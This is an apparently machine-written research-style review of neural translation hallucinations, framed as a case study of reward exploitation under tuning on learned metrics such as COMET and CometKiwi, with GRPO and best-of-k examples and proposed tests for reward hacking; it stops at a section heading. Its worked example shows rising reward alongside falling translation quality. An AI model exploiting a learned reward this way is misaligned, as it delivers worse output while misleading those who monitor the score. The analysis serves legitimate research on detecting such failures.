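# Neural translation hallucinations as a case study of reward exploitation

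## Translation models, learned scores and the meaning of reward exploitation

Neural machine translation uses a neural network to translate text from one language into another. The network learns from source sentences paired with human translations, and its output is nearly always fluent, which can hide odd faults. A system sometimes returns the source sentence unchanged, produces text in the wrong language, or generates a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. A translation whose content is detached from the source is called a hallucination, and researchers have studied hallucinations for about a decade.

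Most systems in the classic studies were trained only to imitate human translations. Developers further tune many newer systems to raise a learned score, which a second neural network computes. The score only approximates human judgement, so tuning can push a model towards outputs that score highly without being good translations. This is reward exploitation, also known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. The problem extends well beyond translation, because developers also tune general-purpose language models on learned scores. Translation is convenient for studying it because the faults are familiar and a bilingual reader can usually tell quickly whether an output is wrong.

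### How a translation model produces a sentence

A translation model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a source sentence x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole translation y₁ … yₙ is the product of these probabilities, or in logarithms a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

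The last token is an end marker, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the sequence log-probability, a common measure of the model's confidence in its output. The formula applies to encoder-decoder models, which process the source in one component and write the translation with another, and to general language models that take the instruction and the source as one text. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports that encoder-decoders still dominate production translation.

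Likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the total log-probability of the human translations in the training data. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, repeat two criticisms of this method. During training the model always continues a human translation, but in use it has to continue its own, which may already contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The training loss is also computed word by word, although people care about the whole sentence. Likelihood training also never grades a sentence that the model itself wrote, which matters more for reward exploitation than either criticism.

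Translating with a trained model requires choosing one sentence from an enormous number, usually by beam search. Beam search keeps the n most probable partial translations, extends each by every possible next token, keeps the n most probable results, and stops when the best one ends in the end marker. It looks for high-probability output, but high probability is a poor guide to quality. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search that always finds the most probable output and ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of them, the most probable output was the empty string. Beam search with n = 10 missed the most probable output for 57.7% of sentences and scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard quality measure. Exact search scored 2.1, so the system translated well partly because beam search often failed to find the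 most probable output.

### Scoring a translation

BLEU counts the runs of consecutive words that a translation shares with a human reference translation. ChrF does much the same with runs of characters. Both take little compute, and an unrelated sentence scores close to zero because it shares so little with the reference. Their weakness is that good paraphrases get lower scores for using different words.

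Learned metrics address this by predicting the rating a person would give. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) feeds the reference and the translation into BERT, a pre-trained language model, and adds a layer that outputs a predicted rating. Because human ratings are scarce, the developers first trained it on about 6.5 million synthetic pairs. They made these from Wikipedia sentences by filling in masked words, translating to another language and back, and dropping words. They dropped words partly to prepare the metric for degenerate output such as truncated sentences. On the 2017 test data for translation into English, BLEURT's rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.625, compared with 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU.

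COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also uses the source. In its main form, a multilingual encoder turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors. The metric multiplies the translation's vector by each of the other two and also takes their absolute differences from it, and a small network maps the results to a score. Training minimises the squared error between this score and human ratings.

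Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source and translation into one text, runs it through a multilingual encoder and predicts the rating from the output. Its first stage of training used 657,000 human-rated translations in 24 language pairs. QE is attractive for tuning a model because it needs no human translations at tuning time, so any text in the source language can be used.

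| Scorer | Uses the source | Uses a reference | What the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | no | yes | shared runs of words or characters |
| BLEURT | no | yes | prediction of human ratings |
| COMET | yes | yes | prediction of human ratings |
| CometKiwi (QE) | yes | no | prediction of human ratings |

A learned metric is reliable only on text like that in its training data, which is mostly real translation attempts rated by people. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested COMET on other kinds of text, using references in the requested language. For English-to-Ukrainian, one system's genuine output averaged 0.832, and the same system's Russian translations of the same sentences averaged 0.807. Random fluent Ukrainian scored 0.472 and empty lines scored 0.329, although a person following the rating guidelines would give an empty line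 zero. CometKiwi doesn't use a reference, so, as Zouhar and colleagues point out, it has no information about which language the user requested.

The same kind of model serves as a metric when it evaluates a system and as a reward when it trains one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that research on metrics and research on reward models do the same job with different terminology and make little use of each other's work. Fewer than 10% of the papers they cite come from the other field. This may partly explain why lessons from translation have spread slowly.

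### Tuning on a score

Tuning on a score changes the training objective. The model being trained, called the policy, samples translations y of a source x, and the scorer returns a reward r(x, y) for each. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over sources and the model's own translations.

Minimum risk training is one of the earliest methods of the kind in neural translation. Shen and colleagues define a loss Δ(y, h) between an output y and the human translation h, for instance BLEU with a minus sign, and minimise its expected value, the risk. Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so the method samples a small set S and rescales the probabilities within it:

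Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, summing over y′ in S

risk = Σ Q(y | x) · Δ(y, h), summing over y in S

The constant α sets how sharply Q concentrates probability on the likelier candidates. In their illustration, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. Moving their probabilities from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) lowers the risk from −0.50 to −0.83 and gives the best candidate the highest probability. The scorer need not be differentiable, so any metric can be used. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replace BLEU with BLEURT, COMET and other metrics, and apply minimum risk training after likelihood training.

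Best-of-k fine-tuning is simpler. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled eight translations of each source sentence and kept the one with the highest QE reward. They then fine-tuned the model on the kept translations by ordinary likelihood, and repeated the whole process for 10 or 20 rounds.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the method in most current work. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. The policy samples a group of outputs for one input, and each output gets an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

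Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, and a clipping rule limits the incentive to change any probability far in one step. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages where rewards within a group barely differ. With a learned reward, those small differences may well be noise.

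Most GRPO set-ups also include a KL penalty. Before tuning starts, developers freeze a copy of the model, the reference model, and the training objective becomes

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities. It grows as the policy puts more weight on outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 with 64 samples per question; Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used β = 0.01 with 8 samples per sentence to tune translation models. GRPO replaces the raw reward with a standardised advantage, so the scale of the reward hardly affects how strongly a given β constrains the policy. Best-of-k fine-tuning, as He and colleagues describe it, has no KL term.

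Recent translation systems already use these methods. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes tuning a translation version of Google's Gemma on several rewards at once, including two learned QE scores and chrF. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, used a reward that was half chrF++ (a variant of chrF) and half MetricX, a learned metric, and restored the KL penalty that its tuning method had left out.

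### A worked example

He et al. give an example in which their QE model scored two faulty translations above the correct one. The source is a Chinese heading, and the correct English, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, though the request was for English, and an English version that added invented advice about drinking responsibly scored 5.60.

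Suppose the policy starts by producing the correct version 98% of the time and each of the two bad ones 1% of the time. Under best-of-8 fine-tuning, a bad output is kept whenever one appears among the eight samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If the model then reproduces the kept outputs exactly, the next round starts with 15% bad outputs and ends with about 73%. After a third round, almost all outputs are bad. Real runs change more gradually because fine-tuning reproduces its data only loosely and because, for many sentences, no bad output outscores the correct one.

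GRPO leads to the same result in a different way. In a group of eight outputs with seven correct translations and one padded one, the padded output gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38, so the update makes correct translations less likely. The advantages stay practically the same if the gap in reward shrinks from 2.76 to 0.01.

The KL penalty slows this down. For a policy that could take on any distribution, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to multiply each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The β values in the table below apply to raw rewards, so they are not comparable with the GRPO settings above.

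| Output | Reward | Before tuning | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct English | 2.84 | 98.0% | 93.9% | 82.0% | 25.8% |
| English with invented advice | 5.60 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 13.2% | 65.7% |
| German | 4.58 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Average reward | | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The average reward rises from left to right while the share of correct translations falls. Someone watching only the reward would think the run was going well. The penalty also does not depend on whether an output is good or bad. It discourages any change from the starting probabilities, including improvements, and an output with zero starting probability would stay at zero however well it scored.

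### Three tests for reward exploitation

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking as optimisation that systematically shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a lower true one. The true reward is not observable, so a working definition needs things one can measure. An output counts here as reward exploitation if it passes three tests:

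1. The reward scores it at least as high as a correct output for the same input.
2. An independent judge finds it worse than the correct output.
3. Outputs of its kind become more frequent as optimisation gets stronger.

The first test needs a correct output for comparison. Liu and colleagues show a case where MetricX rated a Korean answer to a request for Chinese at −2.36, better than the −2.91 it gave the Chinese output printed beside it (zero is the best score). But that Chinese output contains the whole translation twice. The example reveals a serious weakness in the metric, but it does not quite show that MetricX would score the Korean answer above a correct translation.

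For the second test, the best judge is a person who knows both languages. An automatic metric must not be closely related to the reward. Yan and colleagues found that metrics sharing a pre-trained model move together during tuning, and in one of He and colleagues' runs with a QE reward, COMET rose slightly while BLEURT fell steeply. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, who tuned on CometKiwi and a sentence-similarity score, describe a 2022 version of COMET as fully independent of their reward. That seems too generous, because CometKiwi was developed from the COMET framework. Their other main metric, chrF++, is much more independent of the reward.

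In the third test, stronger optimisation can mean more training steps, more samples per input or a smaller β. This test separates exploitation from a scorer's ordinary mistakes. Every learned metric overrates some bad translations, and if those stay as rare after tuning as before, the model has not exploited the metric's errors. The whisky outputs pass the first test on their scores, and reading them is enough to see that they pass the second. For the third, He and colleagues counted wrong-language outputs and outputs of abnormal length during training, and both surged in the later stages.

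A hallucination from a system trained only by likelihood does not meet this definition merely by being a hallucination. It easily passes the second test, but nobody tuned the system on a reward, so there is no reward to check for the first test and no optimisation against one to trace for the third. A learned metric could later give the hallucination a high score, but that would reveal a flaw in the metric, not why the system wrote the sentence. Any claim that a classic translation fault is also an exploitative output therefore needs evidence from the particular case.

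Beam search is a borderline case under this rule because it maximises a score, the model's own probability. The empty translation often has a higher probability than any real one, though it is obviously worse. In the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaks at a beam size of 10 and falls with wider beams because the outputs become too short. This resembles exploitation, with search in place of tuning, but it falls outside the definition because the score is not a learned reward and no one tuned a model on it. The findings also concern empty and shortened outputs, and do not show that wider beams produce more hallucinations.

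Tuning on a learned metric is not exploitation by itself either. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), models tuned on BLEURT scored much higher on BLEURT, and human evaluators found that their translations conveyed more of the source.

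## The kinds of faulty translation and where they come from

Translation systems made strange mistakes long before anyone tuned them on learned scores, and those mistakes are the baseline for judging a tuned system. To show that a reward caused a fault, researchers need to know how often the fault occurs without a reward, and why. They have named the main faults but do not always use the names in the same way.

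### Labelling an output

Someone who reads both languages can label most faulty outputs by going through these seven types in order and stopping at the first that fits.

1. Copying: the output is the source sentence, or most of it. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, call an output a copy if the words it shares with the source make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two sentences, leaving out punctuation and numbers. Their English-to-French model returned an English sentence about the first nine episodes of a Wild West series almost unchanged. The nearest type is off-target output, since a copy is in the wrong language too. Names and fractions may rightly stay as they are.

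2. Off-target output: the text is in a language other than the one requested. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, show a French sentence about an Australian opinion poll that should have become German and came out as good English. It differs from copying in that the model did translate the sentence.

3. Oscillatory output: an inadequate output that repeats words or phrases without cause. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia", from a German sentence that defines the term. Because the key word survives, it is easy to confuse with strongly detached output. The repetition decides the matter, unless the source repeats itself too.

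4. Fully detached output: fluent text that bears no relation to the source. In the same collection, a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and marvelling became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Both sentences are about hotels, so a hurried reader might call the output strongly detached, but nothing that the source states is left.

5. Strongly detached output: fluent text that keeps only a fragment of the source's content. A complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets, especially in Stockholm, became a sentence about a hotel near the station in central Stockholm. Only the city survives. Fully detached output is the nearest type, and a very bad mistranslation can look similar.

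6. Omission: the output translates part of the source and leaves out the rest. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, quote a German fragment about something recorded in Brussels in June, which became just "Brussels". They came across it in a set of supposed hallucinations, so omission and strong detachment evidently get mixed up in practice. Here the output adds nothing of its own.

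7. Over-generation: the output contains a translation plus material that the source does not support. In another of Vasileva and Sim's examples, an English sentence about "its" missile programme became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's. A long addition can look like strong detachment. A short one can be hard to tell from a helpful clarification, such as writing out "NSW" as New South Wales for Italian readers.

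Some of these labels are much more reliable than others. Guerreiro and colleagues had two professional translators label the same 400 outputs and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.89 for fully detached output, 0.86 for oscillatory output and 0.73 for omissions, but only 0.45 for strongly detached output. A small change in the number of strongly detached outputs may therefore be due to who labelled them.

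A single output can also fit two labels. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that translated a sentence about a hotel correctly and then repeated the same Chinese character over and over. Labelling stretches of text separately avoids having to choose one label for the whole output. For *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional translators labelled 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs this way.

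### What counts as a hallucination

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee et al., 2018) defines a model as hallucinating when a small change to the source makes its output vastly different and inadequate. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) keeps this definition for one category, hallucinations under perturbation, and adds a second, natural hallucinations, for severely inadequate translations of unaltered sentences. Natural hallucinations consist of detached and oscillatory outputs. The 2021 paper excludes copies and shortened outputs, which, according to the paper, the 2018 study treated as hallucinations.

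Later studies define hallucination differently. Guerreiro and colleagues introduced the split between fully and strongly detached output after finding that many fluent hallucinations keep something of the source. They exclude omissions and wrong names or dates, because they see a wrong name as a failed attempt to translate a particular part of the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, classifies swapped names and altered numbers as strongly detached output. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues treat hallucination and omission as separate faults, each of which can be full or partial. Wu and colleagues (2025) use the broadest definition, which covers any output that breaks the translation instruction or departs from the source, so it again includes copies and off-target outputs.

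"Hallucination rates" from different papers are seldom comparable because the papers count different faults. If a rate includes output in the wrong language, fixing the prompt can lower it sharply without changing how often the model invents content. From here on, "hallucination" means fully or strongly detached output, and oscillatory output counts only if its content is also detached. Where a study counts more than this, the term used is "faults".

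### Copying: noisy data and wide search

Copying starts in the training data. Developers supplement human translations with text from the web, where the supposed translation of a page is sometimes the same page in the same language. Ott and colleagues found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard collections, English–German and English–French, were copies. Their English–French model then copied more often than that, and the rate rose with the width of the beam:

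| Beam size | Copies among the outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

The probabilities of individual tokens explain the rise in copying. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, close to the actual share of copies in the training data, but after copying three tokens it was almost certain to copy the next.

Suppose, for example, that a correct translation has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.75. The copy also has 20 tokens, with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8 for the first three and 0.99 for each of the rest. After one token the copy is far behind, at 0.02 against 0.75, so a narrow beam drops it. The copy takes the lead only at the eighteenth token. A beam wide enough to keep it until then will return it, because the complete copy has a probability of 0.0067 and the complete translation 0.0032.

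A better model would not necessarily copy less. A sentence usually has many correct translations, which share the probability. In the English–French training data, one short sentence about a president cutting off a speaker occurs almost 800 times, with 36 different translations. Each correct translation of a long sentence may be less probable than a copy of the source, so even a model that matched its training data perfectly could have a copy as its most probable output. Ott and colleagues also drew random samples from models trained with different amounts of copying. The samples contained about as many copies as the training data, if partial copies are included. The models had therefore learned about the right rate of copying, and the search for probable outputs increased it.

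Even small amounts of copying in the training data do a lot of damage. Ott and colleagues took a clean English–German collection and replaced some of the translations with copies of the source sentences. With 1% copies, BLEU at a beam size of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, it fell by more than half at every beam size except 1. Two simple remedies worked well on real data: filtering the training pairs, and discarding any finished candidate that shared at least half its words with the source.

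Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, changed the rule for choosing an output instead. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a pool of translations at random from the model and picks the one most similar, on average, to the whole pool:

score(s) = average of u(s, s′) over all s′ in the pool

Here u is a similarity measure such as BLEU or chrF. A copy may be the most probable single output, but its average similarity to the other translations is low. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search copied around half of the sentences, and the consensus method copied fewer than 10%. When copies made up 5% to 25% of the training data, the consensus method led by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic to German.

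The protection is limited because copies of the same sentence are identical and so raise each other's scores. Suppose that in a pool of ten, any two different translations have a similarity of 0.5, and a copy and a translation have a similarity of 0.1. With three copies in the pool, each translation scores 0.43 and each copy 0.37. With four, each translation scores 0.39 and each copy 0.46, so a copy is chosen.

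The consensus rule also inherits the biases of its similarity measure. Müller and Sennrich got translations that were too short when they used BLEU as the measure, and too long when they used a version of chrF that rewards coverage of the reference. They could raise the score on any of their evaluation metrics by choosing a closely related measure for u. This is a mild form of the problem with learned rewards, and it appeared without any tuning of the model.

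### Detachment and repetition: memorised sentences and mismatched pairs

Lee and colleagues suspected that hallucinations came from instability in the decoder, the component that writes the translation, but their attempts to build a remedy on this idea were inconclusive. Raunak and colleagues looked to the training data instead. They used a simplified version of the 2018 perturbation test:

1. Translate a sentence from the training data, and continue only if the output is reasonably close to the human translation (an adjusted BLEU above 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1).
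2. Put one common word at the beginning of the source and translate again.
3. Count a hallucination if the new output has almost nothing in common with the old one (an adjusted BLEU below 0.01).
4. Repeat with other words. Raunak and colleagues used 30, drawn from the 100 most common.

They hypothesised that the test would catch sentences the model had memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten German-to-English models, each on a random part of the same 160,000 sentence pairs. For every pair, they compared the chrF of models that had seen it with that of models that had not. A large gap means that a model translates the sentence well only if it was trained on that pair. One of the most memorised pairs translates "mjam" repeated four times as "gobble" repeated four times.

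Under the test, 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences. Counting every inserted word separately, the totals were 431 and 1. The size of the gap depended on the measure of memorisation. It was 42 against 2 when BLEU replaced chrF, and only 8 against 4 with exact matches. The memorised sentences produced more hallucinations under every measure, and the number of hallucinations rose steadily with the memorisation value.

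The test measures fragility, which isn't quite the same as detachment. An output can change completely and still be related to the source, and a model can write detached text for an unaltered sentence. Fragility is also rare in larger systems. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, using misspellings and capitalisation errors as well as inserted words, on four conventional models that cover about 100 languages. Rates averaged between 0.08% and 0.30% for languages with little training data and were practically zero for languages with plenty. Hallucinations on unaltered sentences were a much bigger problem, with rates well above 10% in some translation directions, mostly out of English or between languages with little data.

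Raunak and colleagues deliberately created hallucinations on unaltered sentences to explain why they occur. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the 160,000 good ones, in four different patterns, and trained a model on each mixture. "Repeated" below means that 21 sentences occur 1,000 times each. They read each model's translations of 21 test sentences. In the patterns with repeated source sentences, those were the same 21 sentences.

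| Mismatched pairs added | German to English, 21 sentences | English to German, 21 sentences | BLEU on the normal test set (German to English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no hallucinations | no hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Different sources, different targets | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact training sentences | 2 hallucinations, both exact training sentences | 33.26 |
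| Repeated sources, different targets | 16 oscillatory outputs | 10 oscillatory outputs | 34.03 |
| Repeated sources, each with one fixed target | all 21 wrong targets reproduced | all 21 wrong targets reproduced | 33.89 |

Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, the model that had seen a few targets repeatedly produced a footballer's remark about a victory, while the model that had seen the same sources with constantly changing targets produced a rambling sentence about "the us" and "the past". The second model plausibly uses phrases that are common everywhere because no single sentence fits a thousand unrelated targets. Raunak and colleagues offer a similar explanation, decoder instability, but did not test it closely.

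In the last column, BLEU on the normal test set barely changed, even for the model that produced rambling translations of 16 of 21 sentences. An average quality score can look good even when a model fails badly on particular inputs.

The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, but not that they cause most of the hallucinations in ordinary systems. A 2022 study by Guerreiro and colleagues suggests a less direct cause. They trained a German-to-English model on a much larger collection without adding any noise. Its fully detached outputs included 44 different sentences, only 4 of which were exact copies of training sentences. The others contained long stretches that were common in the training data. A model can assemble a sentence like "The staff were very friendly and helpful" from thousands of hotel reviews without reproducing any one of them.

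Hallucinations can also spread from one model to the next through synthetic training data. In knowledge distillation, developers train a new model on an older model's translations. In back-translation, they have a model translate real target-language sentences into the source language, then use the resulting pairs as extra training data. Raunak and colleagues estimated the number of hallucinations in such data automatically. Among the 1% of pairs with the lowest similarity in meaning, they counted outputs that repeated phrases or that the model had given for several different sources.

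By this estimate, the original 160,000 pairs contained 41 hallucinations. A model trained on them without added noise produced 120 when it translated the same sources, and a model trained with repeated targets produced 688. In back-translation of a million sentences, the model trained on different sources with different targets produced 5,009, and the model with repeated targets produced 7,280. The real number for repeated targets may have been far higher, because the 1% limit caps the count at about 10,000, and 176,184 outputs in that run belonged to more than one source. The rule also missed most oscillatory output, so the low counts for the two patterns with repeated sources (3 and 12) are weak evidence about repetition.

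### Off-target output: weak signals about the target language

Wrong-language output is mainly a problem of multilingual models, in which a marker in the input specifies the target language. It is worst in zero-shot translation, where the model had no direct training pairs for the two languages. Chen and colleagues trained a model on English paired with each of ten other languages and tested it on the 90 directions among those ten. On average, 29% of the outputs were in the wrong language, and for Turkish to Gujarati the figure was 95%.

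Of the off-target outputs, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source. The high share of English is unsurprising, since half of the training directions were into English. Scarce data is also part of the explanation, as the average off-target rate between two low-resource languages was 50%. But the rate between two high-resource languages was still 27%, higher than in directions that mixed the two groups, so scarce data can't be the only other cause.

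Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder, the component that processes the source. They had the model translate the same French sentences into each of the other languages and compared the encoder's outputs. Only the outputs for Turkish and Romanian formed clearly separate groups. Most of the others were mixed with the outputs for English, which left the decoder with little information about which language to produce.

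Overlapping vocabulary seems to contribute to off-target output. The languages shared one set of tokens, and on a balanced set of training data, translation directions between languages with similar token frequencies had more off-target output. The correlation between the off-target rate and the KL divergence of the two languages' token frequencies averaged −0.77. Chen and colleagues supported the link with an experiment in which they gave each language its own tokens in the decoder. The average off-target rate fell from 29% to 5%, although the model grew from 308 million to 515 million parameters. Splitting only the most widely shared tokens brought the rate down to 8% without the extra size.

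Using separate tokens in the encoder as well instead raised the rate to 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then learned to infer the output language from the input language rather than from the marker. Their training data always paired non-English input with English output, so this shortcut worked until someone requested a translation from one non-English language into another.

### Applying the three tests

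These faults involve no reward, so they fall outside the definition of reward exploitation. But the three tests can separate copying from detachment if the model's own probability replaces the reward.

Copying under wide beams passes all three tests. Copied sentences had very high probabilities in Ott and colleagues' samples, and wider beams found them because they were more probable than the alternatives. A copy is worse than a correct translation, and BLEU, which does not depend on the model's probability, dropped. Copies became more common as the search got stronger, rising from 2.6% to 3.5%. The empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found follow the same pattern.

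Ordinary detachment does not show this pattern. Hallucinations tend to have low sequence log-probabilities, which makes them easier to detect. This doesn't settle the first test, because it compares them with outputs for other sentences, not with a correct translation of the same sentence. The evidence on the third test is clearer. Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) took 200 outputs with low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each by switching off random parts of the network, and kept the alternative with the highest QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of hallucinations fell to about a third. Choosing by the model's own log-probability worked almost as well. Selecting for a higher score made hallucinations rarer, whereas exploitation would have made them more common. However, the selection was mild, and optimising the same QE score over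 thousands of steps could have a different result.

Amplification through synthetic data complicates the third test. Best-of-k fine-tuning, as He and colleagues used it, repeatedly trains a model on its own outputs. Raunak and colleagues' results suggest that such training data can accumulate hallucinations even when no reward has selected them. A rise in faults over successive rounds therefore does not by itself show that the reward caused it. A useful control would be a second run that keeps one of the k outputs at random. Only faults that increase faster under the reward than in the control run would count as exploitation.

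### How the faults differ in large language models

A general language model translates by following an instruction, which creates new ways to fail. Guerreiro and colleagues saw this in 2023, when they tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT alongside conventional systems. ChatGPT's faults were mostly off-target output, over-generation and failed attempts to translate.

Small models often fail to start translating at all. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on translation from English and counted every unfaithful output as a fault, including empty outputs, copies and text in the wrong language. The fault rate was 19% for Chinese, 29% for Russian, 31% for Japanese and 42% for Arabic. Fine-tuning on 20,000 randomly chosen English–Chinese pairs cut the rate for Chinese to 3.6%, so most of the Chinese faults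 did not come from a lack of ability.

The same study located part of the mechanism inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features, and looked for features that were active whenever the model had to translate. Doubling the strength of one such feature lowered the fault rate for Chinese from 19% to 10%. It also lowered the rate for Russian, Japanese and Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese data. Switching off a group of these features in one layer raised the fault rate by 48 percentage points.

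Whether an output counts as faulty depends partly on how faults are labelled. As a side effect, amplifying the feature made the model begin its output more often with a phrase such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the frequency rose from 46% to 77%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the way the model commits to the task, and the fault rate they measured fell. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, label the same kind of prefix as over-generation, so by their standard amplifying the feature reduces one kind of fault but increases another.

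In large commercial models, faults are rare on ordinary text in major languages. For their 2025 benchmark, Wu and colleagues had four such models translate about four million English sentences into 11 languages. Three other models screened the 16 million outputs, and professional linguists checked the ones they flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 faults, or about one in 3,000 outputs. The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. The benchmark is much better known for rates between 33% and 84%, which come from running 17 models on the sources of those 5,435 faults. Because each of these sentences had already produced a fault in at least one model, the rates are useful for comparing models on such sentences but don't measure how often faults occur in everyday use.

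The mix of faults varies by model. For Qwen3-Max, 69% of the confirmed faults were additions. In one, the source said only that someone "got" a device, but the translation said they bought it on a named Chinese shopping site. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, about two thirds of the confirmed faults were translations into the wrong language, usually one closely related to the right language or written in the same script, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. Most wrong-language output from Chen and colleagues' older system was in English.

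Additions are the hardest of these faults to spot, because they are fluent and fit the context. Vasileva and Sim found 22 over-generations among 197 English-to-Italian translations, some only one word long. In one, a view of the sea became a breathtaking view. They also describe outputs in which the model refuses to translate text because it is vulgar, threatening or under copyright, or comments on the text instead. Such a refusal fits the definition of fully detached output, but a short rule or a second model can recognise it far more easily than it can recognise an invented sentence about hotel staff.

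Classic detachment still occurs in languages with very little data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports it in translation into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. The outputs included random text, text on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and real translations with invented additions. Many had religious themes, perhaps because religious texts make up much of the available text in such languages. Some contained racist, sexist or violent content, or misinformation.

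There are early hints that reinforcement learning affects these faults. Wu and colleagues in 2025 compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a related model with more reinforcement learning. They found that V3's wrong-language output was concentrated on Arabic targets and R1's on Vietnamese, where R1 had a failure figure of 87.9%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model tuned with PPO, had the highest overall fault rate on their benchmark, 84%. But it is also one of the smallest of the 17 models, and size alone could account for much of its result. The benchmark gives no reward scores for the faulty outputs and does not track their frequency during training, so its results can't distinguish reward exploitation from the other causes.

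## Detecting faulty translations, and how well each method works

A large translation system produces millions of outputs, too many for people to read, and very few are hallucinations, so detectors pick out suspicious outputs. Most detectors compute a score for each output and flag everything beyond a threshold. The score can come from the text alone, from signals inside the translation model, or from a second model that compares the translation with the source. Some detectors also need a human reference translation, so they are useful for research but not for live translation.

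### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of hallucinations that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, and the false positive rate is the share of other outputs that the detector flags. All three depend on the score threshold for flagging. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen other output. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

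A detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because hallucinations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million translations are hallucinations. A detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other translations raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

A random sample of translations would contain almost no hallucinations, so researchers fill their test sets with suspicious outputs. This raises precision by making hallucinations more common, but also lowers it because the outputs that aren't hallucinations are harder to judge than average. Test results are therefore good for comparing detectors, but not for estimating how many false alarms to expect in normal use.

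### Rules on the output text

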